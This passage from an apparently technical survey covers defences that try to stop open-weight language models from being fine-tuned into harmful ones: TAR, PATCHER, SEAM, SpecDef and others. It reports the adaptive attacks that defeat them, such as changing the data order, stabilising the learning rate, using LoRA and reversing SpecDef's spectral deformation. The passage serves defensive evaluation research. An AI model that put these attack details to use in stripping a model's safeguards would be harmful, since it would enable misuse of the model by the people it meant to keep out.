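Antibody's other half works during fine-tuning, so it is available only to a provider. It compares the probability that the model gives to the customer's answer y with the probability of a generic refusal $y_r$, and weights each example in a batch in proportion to

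$$\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_r\mid x)}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

With τ = 1, an answer ten times as likely as a refusal gets 100 times the weight of an answer one-tenth as likely as a refusal. Examples that the model is more likely to refuse than answer therefore have little influence.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples of school mathematics, some of which they replaced with harmful ones. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the tuned model answered unsafely.

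| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.1% | 10.7% | 15.6% | 19.1% | 23.9% | 27.9% |
| Vaccine | 1.3% | 7.2% | 13.1% | 19.6% | 23.6% | 29.3% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| Antibody | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Neither Booster nor Antibody reduced accuracy on the mathematics, which averaged 16.2% with Booster and 15.1% with Antibody, against 11.3% with ordinary safety training. Booster protected well when harmful examples were rare, but its failures rose quickly as the share of harmful examples grew. Failures also rose with longer training and higher learning rates.

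Antibody's results are much better, but they are little evidence of how well it protects released weights. With 20% harmful data, the flatness penalty alone reduced unsafe answers from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the reweighting of the customer's examples lowered the figure to 4.4%, and training the model to refuse after the simulated step lowered it to 1.2%. Nguyen and colleagues did not report results for the flatness penalty and refusal training without the reweighting, which someone who downloads the model can leave out.

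*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, published in September 2026, combines Vaccine's activation shifts with Booster's penalty. It examines whether the combination improves every aspect of safety or improves some while worsening others.

### TAR: simulating many steps

TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates longer attacks. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

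where $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the model is still safe after an attack, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the released model keeps its ordinary abilities. The main experiments tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of reach, and training went as follows:

1. Apply an initial safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, and compute the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ at several points along the way.
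3. Apply these gradients to the original weights, as if the attack had only added a fixed change to them. This avoids the cost of differentiating through the whole attack.
4. Add the gradient of $L_{\text{retain}}$, update the model, and return to step 2, for 750 rounds in all.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it very high for the first few steps, but it then fell quickly. They got better results by maximising entropy, which trains the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. The attacker's loss then stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

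The hardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct was tested with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks in each of three fields, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks varied in data, learning rate, training algorithm and other settings. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, no defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
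| After attack, four other safeguards | 61.3–66.0% | 44.3–47.5% | 41.3–42.2% |
| After attack, TAR | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Other subjects, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other subjects, TAR before attack | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

TAR was far more robust than the other safeguards in these tests, but it greatly reduced accuracy on other subjects, which affects every user. The average drop was 10.6 percentage points, and the biosecurity model lost almost a fifth of its original accuracy on those subjects. A weaker setting kept accuracy on other subjects at 62.5%, but let accuracy on hazardous biology recover to 39.9%.

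The biosecurity model could still learn from harmless fine-tuning. Training it on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous knowledge score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a well-meaning user whose data accidentally include hazardous material could get a model that performs poorly at everything.

TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. The average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. The hardened model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

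Hardening a model against simulated attacks assumes that real attacks will resemble them. Training on simulated attacks of 64 steps gave steady protection for about 500 steps of a real attack, and longer simulated attacks made the protection last longer. Protection was less consistent against LoRA and similar methods, and against some learning rates that training had not covered.

Two episodes in TAR's development show how much the defence depends on the simulated attacks resembling the real ones. An early version failed against attacks that trained on harmless text before hazardous text, which raised accuracy on hazardous biology to 58.7%. Adding a short attack of this kind to the simulation lowered the figure to 29.7%, but the researchers had to know about the attack to do this. They also found that a software bug had made their test attacks present the data in orders that the simulated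 attacks had already used. After they fixed it, protection still held for 500 steps against nearly all attacks, but by 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the data.

### PATCHER: reusing a long attack

TAR runs a new attack for every update, so simulating much longer attacks would cost too much. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method called PATCHER. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then returns to the model it started from and trains it on safety examples for 1,000 steps, minimising

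$$\alpha\,L_s(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_s(\theta),$$

where $L_s$ is the loss on safe answers and α is 0.5. The model therefore has to refuse both with and without the attacker's change. The program repeats the cycle 15 times with a fresh δ. This took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when the attack and the defence ran in parallel on separate processors.

The paper offers some theory for simulating long attacks. It compares the gradient that PATCHER follows with the one that would actually improve safety after a real attack. For a small learning rate η, the relative error is at most about

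$$aT+b\,(T-S),$$

where S and T are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks, and a and b are proportional to η and depend on the shape of the losses. Suppose that a and b are both 0.0001 and the real attack lasts 1,000 steps. The bound is 0.17 if the developer simulates 300 steps and 0.10 if they simulate all 1,000. For a real attack of 10,000 steps, simulating 300 gives a bound of about 2. The possible error is then larger than the gradient itself, so the bound no longer shows that training moves the model in a useful direction. The result concerns the quality of the training signal and does not limit the harm that the attacked model can do.

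In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics examples. PATCHER reduced the average attack success rate over three benchmarks from 51.1% to 20.9%, without reducing mathematics accuracy. It was less effective when the harmful examples came from an unfamiliar dataset. The attack success rate on one benchmark was then 71.4% with PATCHER, compared with 76.1% with ordinary safety training. Llama 3 8B protected with PATCHER still complied with 56.4% and 55.5% of the requests in two of the benchmarks, down from above 90% without it.

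The researchers also tested PATCHER against adaptive attackers. The next table gives some of the results, again as averages over the three benchmarks.

| Change to the attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful examples come last | 44.5% | 30.8% |
| General instructions replace the mathematics | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| A loss that contrasts harmful answers with refusals | 46.8% | 44.6% |
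| A different training algorithm | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| A higher learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |

In most of the PATCHER paper's own tests, the method was better than ordinary safety training, but several simple changes to the attack doubled or tripled its success, and the contrasting loss removed almost all the advantage. The paper acknowledges that PATCHER remains vulnerable to some learning rates and training algorithms, and suggests adding more kinds of attack to the simulation. That would probably help against the added attacks, as it did for TAR, but an attacker could then look for one that the developer had left out.

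### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

Wang and colleagues take a different approach with SEAM, which tries to make harmful training damage the whole model. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM adds the cosine similarity of the two to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

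Minimising this pushes the gradients towards opposite directions. For example, if $g_a$ is (1, 0) and $g_b$ is (−0.8, 0.6), the similarity is −0.8. A gradient step of 0.1 on harmful data then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08.

Training on this term requires knowing how the gradients change with the weights, which takes too much computation to work out exactly for a large model. SEAM estimates this change by computing each gradient twice, at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones, and using the difference. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this approximation, but not on what an attacker can achieve.

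The full loss has two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attack needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains refusals, and without it the released model's general abilities fell almost to the level of guessing. Attacks left the model's abilities largely intact when $L_{\text{sd}}$ was removed, so this term seems to cause the self-destruction.

SEAM has little downside for ordinary users. Hardening lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four tests of general ability from 51.6% to 50.8%. The hardened model learned four ordinary tasks about as well as the original and wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts.

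Wang and colleagues then attacked the model with 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates. A classifier rated harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Learning rate | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, no defence | 47.3 | 77.5 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Harmfulness, SEAM | 2.6 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| General ability, no defence | 51.7% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
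| General ability, SEAM | 47.9% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 25.8% | 26.6% |

Gentle attacks failed to make the model harmful, and strong ones reduced its general ability to near the level of guessing. These results are among the best of any hardening method here, but another of the paper's tests was less favourable. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its general ability is above 30%. When they hardened the model against some categories of harm and attacked it with others, the gentlest attack produced a harmfulness of 11.7 and a general ability of 49.7%. That attack succeeded by their definition, although harmfulness was still well below the unprotected model's 27.1.

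SEAM is designed for an attacker who simply follows the harmful gradient. Unless the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses are exactly opposite, some changes to the weights lower the harmful loss without raising the ordinary one, and an attacker who trains for both goals may find them. When Wang and colleagues mixed 20% harmful data with ordinary instructions, general ability stayed at 50.8%, so the model did not destroy itself. Harmfulness reached only 9.5, compared with 76.6 without a defence, so the protection came from resistance to learning harm. They report that SEAM also withstood an attack whose loss included a term for ordinary tasks, but they leave to future work attacks designed specifically to preserve the model's abilities.

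The other two self-destruction methods have similar gaps. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. The developer cannot be sure that a longer attack, or one that includes ordinary dialogue, will trigger the same collapse. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that learning to answer them properly should damage its ability to follow instructions. An attacker could try to prevent that damage by including ordinary instructions in the fine-tuning data.

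Wang and colleagues found that a destroyed SEAM model is extremely hard to restore, but an attacker doesn't need to restore it. The attack ruins only a working copy, so the attacker can start again from the released file with different settings.

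## Whether harmful training can be made provably slow

Tests of hardened models usually count the training steps an attacker needs. According to earlier work cited by Hossain and colleagues, designers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred. A proved minimum number of steps would settle this disagreement.

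Rosati, Zeng and colleagues looked for a guarantee that harmful training will be slow in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They treat hardening as convergence-rate control, which means the developer changes the model once, before release, so that lowering the loss on harmful data takes as many steps as possible. They leave out attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch, or to train another model to copy the hardened model's answers.

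### Curvature and the number of steps

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Where it is low, a training program can take long steps, because the slope at the start of a step still roughly holds at the end. Where it is high, a long step overshoots. A loss L is smooth with constant C if, for any two sets of weights,

$$\lVert\nabla L(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta')\rVert\le C\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert,$$

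so C is an upper limit on the curvature in every direction. For plain gradient descent, 1/C is the standard safe learning rate, and above 2/C training can diverge, which means that the weights move further from the solution with each step.

One steep direction in the loss can slow training in all the others. Suppose a model has two weights and the loss is ½Cx² + ½y². If C is 1, a learning rate of 1 brings both weights to their best value, zero, in a single step. If C is 10,000, the safe learning rate is 0.0001. A step at that rate still corrects x at once, but it moves y only 0.01% of the way to zero, and halving the error in y takes about 6,900 steps.

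Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds a form of momentum, has the best general guarantee of any method that uses only gradients. It applies to convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys. If d is the distance from the released weights to the minimum, the loss comes within ε of its lowest value after

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2Cd^2}{\varepsilon}}-1$$

steps. With d = 1, ε = 0.01 and C = 50, T is 99. Raising C ten-thousandfold, to 500,000, makes T 9,999, about a hundred times as many.

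Rosati and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of steps, but their derivation shows only that T steps are enough, not that an attack needs that many. For some losses, no gradient method can do much better, but nobody has proved that this is true of harmful fine-tuning. In the two-weight example, if y started at zero, one step would be enough however large C was. Raising C therefore removes the attacker's assurance that training will be fast, but doesn't prove that it will be slow.

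### Bad minima, distance and curvature

A developer might try to trap the attacker in a bad local minimum, where the harmful loss is still high but every small change to the weights raises it. Rosati and colleagues reject this idea because such points seem to be rare in large networks and finding them is computationally intractable. The attacker could also escape such a point by adding random noise to the training.

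Increasing the distance d would also help, since doubling it roughly doubles T. But a pre-trained model is usually close to weights that do well on a new task, and earlier methods that tried to push the released weights away from harmful ones were ineffective.

That leaves curvature, which has no obvious upper limit. Rosati and colleagues also considered making the gradients very noisy, but researchers had shown in 2018 that such defences are easy to defeat. Making the loss flatter seemed unpromising because it lets the attacker use a higher learning rate.

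### SpecDef: the same outputs with more curvature

Their method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), works on the singular values of a layer's weight matrix. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along its main directions. If H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, and W is one weight matrix, they prove that

$$\sigma_1(H)\ \ge\ \sigma_r(A)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_s(B)\,\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2.$$

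σ₁ is the largest singular value, and A and B stand for the data and the rest of the network. The cosines measure how well the main directions of the three matrices line up. With everything else fixed, multiplying σ₁(W) by 1,000 multiplies this minimum curvature by 1,000. In a small three-layer network, raising σ₁(W) from 1 to 1,000 increased the largest measured curvature from about 1.5 to 580 on average, and the formula gave a minimum of 309.

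SpecDef multiplies some of a layer's largest singular values by α and adds a second layer that cancels the change. The model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors, but the model trains very differently.

A model with two weights shows why. It multiplies its input, 1, by a and then by b, and the target output is 2. With a = b = 1, the output is 1. Under the loss ½(ab − 2)², a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both weights to 1.1 and the output to 1.21. With a = 10,000 and b = 0.0001, the output is also 1, but a step with the same learning rate raises b to about 1,000 and the output to about 10 million.

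A much lower learning rate solves this problem. At 0.00000001, one step doubles b and gives exactly the right answer. In a real model, though, a rate that low leaves the other weights almost unchanged, and the computer's limited precision may round their updates away. Rosati and colleagues find that many language models learn nothing below a rate of about one in a million, so they suggest starting with an α of about a million.

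### What SpecDef did in experiments

In the main tests, SpecDef changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. It needs no training and takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Even with α set to a billion, Llama's scores on four tests of general ability changed by no more than one point.

Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers. They stopped each run when more than 60% of the model's test answers were harmful, or when the model broke down. They judged that a model had broken down when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. They count a breakdown as a success for the defence. The table gives averages over three runs at the lowest and highest of five learning rates.

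| α | Lowest rate: steps | Harmful answers | Runs that broke down | Highest rate: steps | Harmful answers | Runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 293 | 62% | none | 40 | 75% | none |
| 1,000 | 33 | 67% | some | 10 | 25% | some |
| 10,000 | 13 | 62% | some | 10 | 16% | all |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 4% | all | 10 | 3% | all |

With α at a million, the defence held in every run. But an α of 1,000 seems to have helped the attacker at the lowest learning rate. At least one of those three runs produced a working harmful model in far fewer than the usual 293 steps. Rosati and colleagues explain that a moderate increase in curvature makes the gradients larger, which speeds up training as long as the steps don't overshoot. A developer who set α too low could therefore make the model easier to attack.

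SpecDef also stopped LoRA attacks on gpt-oss-20b. Without a defence, these attacks needed 193 to 580 steps, but with α at 10,000 every run broke down within about ten steps. The researchers also tried three training algorithms that account for curvature. Muon was the most effective, but it still broke the model in every run once α reached 100,000.

In these runs, the models broke down at ordinary learning rates rather than training slowly. The researchers chose those rates because the unprotected model trained well at them, but an attacker whose runs kept breaking down would try lower ones. Two smaller experiments covered lower rates. One tested whether an image generator could relearn a painting style that its developers had removed. With α at 10,000, SpecDef gave almost no protection at the two lowest rates, and only an α of a million or more protected the model at every rate tested.

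The other experiment trained a network to separate two intertwined spirals of points and repeated the search for the best learning rate after applying SpecDef. For Adam, a common training algorithm, the best rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0000001, and accuracy after 1,000 passes through the data fell from 81% to 65%. This is the most direct evidence that SpecDef slows down someone who adjusts the learning rate, though the network's layers were only eight units wide.

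### Earlier methods under the same attack

Rosati and colleagues also attacked models that other groups had protected and published. All these models were meant to lack knowledge of hazardous biology, but only some of the groups claim that their methods withstand retraining. Each attack consisted of training the model on 1,020 multiple-choice questions and testing it on 255 others. It ended once accuracy passed 60%, the model broke down, or training reached 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps, with the final accuracy in brackets (guessing would give 25%).

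| Method | Accuracy before attack | Lowest learning rate | Second lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48% | 93 (61%) | 30 (65%) | 10 (61%) |
| ELM | 20% | 120 (61%) | 33 (64%) | 20 (67%) |
| RMU | 26% | 510 (56%) | 40 (63%) | 23 (65%) |
| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 40 (63%) | 33 (65%) |
| GradDiff | 23% | 510 (44%) | 223 (57%) | 50 (62%) |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | 510 (46%) | 73 (61%) | 63 (65%) |
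| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 126 (61%) | 66 (62%) |

TAR lasted longest at the highest rate, but only for 66 steps, compared with about 500 in its designers' tests. At the second-highest rate it reached 64% after about 66 steps as well. Each step used six questions, so the attacker had shown the model only about 400.

The unprotected model started at only 48% and also improved, so passing 60% is not quite the same as recovering the removed knowledge. Some of the gain probably came from practice with this kind of question. But the protected models were supposed to stay near chance, and no method in the table kept them there at the highest rate.

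A model whose original training data had been filtered to remove hazardous biology lasted 126 steps at the highest rate. At the next rate down, it was still at 48% after 510 steps, but it passed 60% in about 200 steps when the attack grouped its examples differently.

### The cost of undoing the slowdown

SpecDef's large singular values also give the attacker something to remove. Let M be the largest singular value in the protected weights. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows the construction can build a model with the same outputs that is at most about m times as large and whose largest singular value is only

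$$M^{1/m}.$$

If M is a million, making the model three times as large reduces it to 100, and making the model six times as large reduces it to 10. The developer can raise M very easily, but squaring M only doubles the factor by which the attacker must enlarge the model.

In a test on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, protecting every layer with SpecDef more than doubled the model's size. Undoing the protection required enlarging the model again, by a factor of about four with α at 100,000 and about ten with α at 10 million. At the higher setting, the memory needed rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Many consumer graphics cards have that much memory.

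The researchers also tested a Llama model with one protected layer and an α of a billion. After they undid the protection, the model relearned hazardous biology in 30 steps, compared with 80 steps without SpecDef.

The theorem concerns the singular values, and lowering them lowers an upper limit on curvature. It doesn't prove that training will then be fast; the evidence for that comes from these experiments. It also gives only an amount of resources that is enough for the attack, and an attack that needs less may exist. Rosati and colleagues also acknowledge a more direct weakness, which is that SpecDef doesn't try to hide its changes.

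This kind of attack is easy to overlook if a certificate counts only training steps. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use such a count in their October 2026 paper. They start counting after any preparation of the model, and they require a certificate of the total compute needed to state the compute for preparation separately. Undoing SpecDef counts as preparation, so a bound on the training steps for the file as released could be correct and still be a poor guide to how much compute an attacker needs.

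### What is proved for ordinary users

An ordinary user trains the released file as it is, and does not try to undo anything. For that user, Rosati and colleagues prove that SpecDef preserves the model's outputs and raises the minimum curvature. The further step, from high curvature to slow training, rests on several assumptions:

- The loss is smooth. Nesterov's bound also needs it to be convex around the released weights, which is not true of large networks in general. A weaker result for other smooth losses concerns the size of the gradient.
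- The user follows the gradient with a learning rate of at most 1/C. The analysis leaves out algorithms that rescale the step for each weight, although most of the experiments used one.
- The main directions of the protected matrix line up at least partly with those of the rest of the network. If either cosine is zero, so is the proved minimum.
- The model is still far from fitting the new data. The theorem is about the curvature of the network's output, which may not carry over to the loss near the end of training.

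The result for algorithms that use curvature is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The speed of these algorithms depends on how quickly the curvature changes. According to an appendix, having larger singular values means the curvature can change faster, but does not guarantee that it will.

The experiments still make it likely that someone who fine-tunes a SpecDef model in the usual way will break it before removing its refusals. The model will also break if they try to teach it something harmless, such as tax law. In an earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues described the method as a lock on training for any task. It might suit a developer who wants people to run a model but not adapt it. But anyone who wants to adapt the model has a reason to remove the lock, which also removes the protection for its refusals.

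### Which defences the theorem covers

Rosati and colleagues argue that a developer can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. Their proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the network's other components don't amplify signals much. These assumptions are reasonable for most current models. The theorem therefore covers SpecDef and any other method that slows training by enlarging singular values.

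They also claim that any method meant to maximise the time harmful training takes is open to this attack, but their appendix does not support so broad a claim. They measured the weights of RepNoise, TAR and several other protected models and found singular values much like those of the unprotected model, with none above about 15. The attacker has no unusually large singular values to reduce, so the theorem does not apply to these methods.

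The appendix suggests that these methods instead flatten the loss only in the particular directions that harmful training would follow. To test this, the researchers designed a different attack and ran it at a learning rate where the protected models had all lasted 510 steps. The RepNoise model then passed 60% accuracy in 26 steps and the RMU model in 23. TAR did better, averaging 51% accuracy when the runs stopped after about 70 steps, and at least one run broke the model. These failures are experimental, so they don't rule out that a better method of the same kind could work.

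SEAM was not in the comparison because its designers had released no model to test. SEAM's self-destruction could succeed even if training were fast, so a theorem about training speed does not rule it out. The researchers did not test Vaccine, Booster or Antibody either, but nothing in the design of these methods requires very large singular values.

A customer of a fine-tuning service cannot rebuild the model, and so cannot use the attack in the theorem. But SpecDef is of little use to the provider, since it would block every customer's training and the provider can already limit the number of steps.

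## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Few defences against harmful fine-tuning come with a proof, so most of the evidence for them consists of failed attacks. Research on image classifiers shows that such evidence can mislead. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In 2017, hardly anyone who designed a defence against adversarial examples tested it against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. About a third did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

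Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of which gave no extra robustness. Almost all the designers had run adaptive attacks, but they had often reused one that beat an older defence, without changing it to suit their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the designers' attacks and needed no new techniques. However, no single attack would have beaten every defence, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. They accepted that some versions of the ideas behind the defences might still help.

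One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can then make the network's predictions jump, so an attacker can no longer follow the gradient to an adversarial example. But adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can look for them in other ways. A hardening method that flattens or scrambles the harmful gradient could fail for the same reason.

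Designers of defences for language models have had similar trouble. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) bypassed twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model reads). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

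### What a test can establish

One successful attack disproves the claim that a defence resists every attack of that kind, but failed attacks don't prove the claim, because the next one might work. A successful attack also puts an upper limit on the resources needed to break the defence, but no number of failed attacks establishes a lower limit.

Testing even a single attack takes several runs, because training involves random choices. Suppose an attack works in 30% of runs. A tester who runs it once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who runs it five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of at least one success. If a tester ran an attack five times and it failed every time, its success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

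### Small changes to the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the published models for two hardening methods, RepNoise and TAR. They mostly used attacks that the methods' designers claimed the models could resist, and changed only details of those attacks.

RepNoise's designers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their program presented the examples in a fixed order, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. The original figures fell within the range of the new results, so they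 were genuine but came from favourable runs.

The researchers repeated three of the TAR designers' own attacks, again five times each. The designers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions from about 25% to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before hardening. The data-order bug that TAR's designers found in their own tests may explain part of the difference.

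The first tests used training programs that the designers had written. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used public program with the same main settings, the attacks on both models became more reliable.

The researchers then investigated why some attacks on TAR had failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss jumped, which probably damaged the model. They therefore made an ordinary adjustment to the attack, keeping the early steps small. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR's protection seems to have depended on unstable training, much as SpecDef's depends on steps that overshoot.

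The attacks did not need harmful data. Training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its hazardous biology knowledge after training on the ordinary text that TAR uses to preserve general knowledge. Qi and colleagues argue that neither method had removed the information. The RepNoise result supports this well, but the TAR result is harder to interpret because an early version of the ordinary text included a lot of biology by mistake.

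### Flaws in the measurements

A test can also underestimate what a model knows without any fine-tuning. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions, no better than guessing, in a test that compared the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's first token. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format, it answered in sentences. People and GPT-4o read the chosen options from these answers, and accuracy was above 45%, so the model had kept much more of the knowledge than the first test showed.

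TAR's designers then released a second version, trained without the misplaced biology texts, and the chat format no longer raised its score. But this version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Broader tests showed other side effects in both versions.

| Before any attack | No defence | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
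| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Writing code | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Compliance with other harmful requests | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

A test of general knowledge alone would show a loss of about ten points but not the near-total loss of mathematical ability. Hardening also made the model comply with more harmful requests of other kinds, perhaps because the extra training weakened its original refusals.

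Averages can hide failures as well. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined listed 28 attacks on hazardous biology and reported the mean. Twenty of them trained on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and both largely defeated the defence. As a simplified example, if the two LoRA attacks raise accuracy to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 25%, the mean is about 28%, which looks like a success even though an attacker would use LoRA and get 65%.

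This study covers only two methods, and TAR did make some of the original attacks less reliable. Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may make attacks take more effort in some cases. Their results refute the broader claim that the two models withstand the kinds of fine-tuning their designers tested.

### Searching for the worst attack

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues automated part of this work. They ran nine attacks on 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two attacks fine-tune on harmless data, six fine-tune on harmful data, and one alters the model's internal representations while the model runs. A search program tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack, or 7,560 trials in total. For each pair, it kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's MMLU-Pro score.

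Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller searches on two larger models, one attack raised the score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so size alone does not protect models in this range.

The hardened models did little better. A method called CRL reduced average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after training on harmless data, a reduction that could be useful against accidents. Under the malicious attacks, average harmfulness was 0.85 with or without CRL.

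TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the original. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit is measured from the model that the attacker receives, so an attack on TAR could count as a success with an accuracy of about 16%. A model that weak may be of little use to someone who needs expert help, so TAR might be more protective than its score suggests, but ordinary users would also receive the weakened model.

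Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods themselves, using the designers' default settings, to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the attacked models' average harmfulness was still at least 0.70.

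The defences' default settings may not have suited these models, and some of their designers had weaker attackers in mind. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with a LoRA attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data were harmful. They tuned Booster and one version of TAR against this attack, then searched again for the attack settings that worked best against the tuned defences.

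Booster now cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning usually reduced the damage to the model's abilities as well. The Booster result is good evidence, though for a limited claim, since the attacker could adjust the settings after the defender had finished. A fine-tuning service could also hold customers to a budget like this by limiting the number of steps and filtering the data.

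People who download a model face no such limits. When the researchers returned to the full LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every case, with or without tuning.

These scores may understate the worst case because the search program adjusted general-purpose attacks. Nobody designed an attack around a particular defence's mechanism, as Qi and colleagues did for TAR. The capability measure used 560 questions, so a result near the 10% limit could fall on either side by chance.

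Another comparison, in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, also shows that hardening often fails against attackers who adjust all the weights. After an attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average attack success rate was 51.1% with ordinary safety training, 54.9% with Booster, 64.3% with Vaccine and 88.1% with TAR. These three hardening methods also did worse on average than ordinary safety training when the harmful examples came from two other datasets. The paper's own method, PATCHER, did better, though its designers may have tuned the rival methods less carefully. Still, the comparison gives no evidence that the earlier methods reliably protect this model.

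### Continuing the same attack

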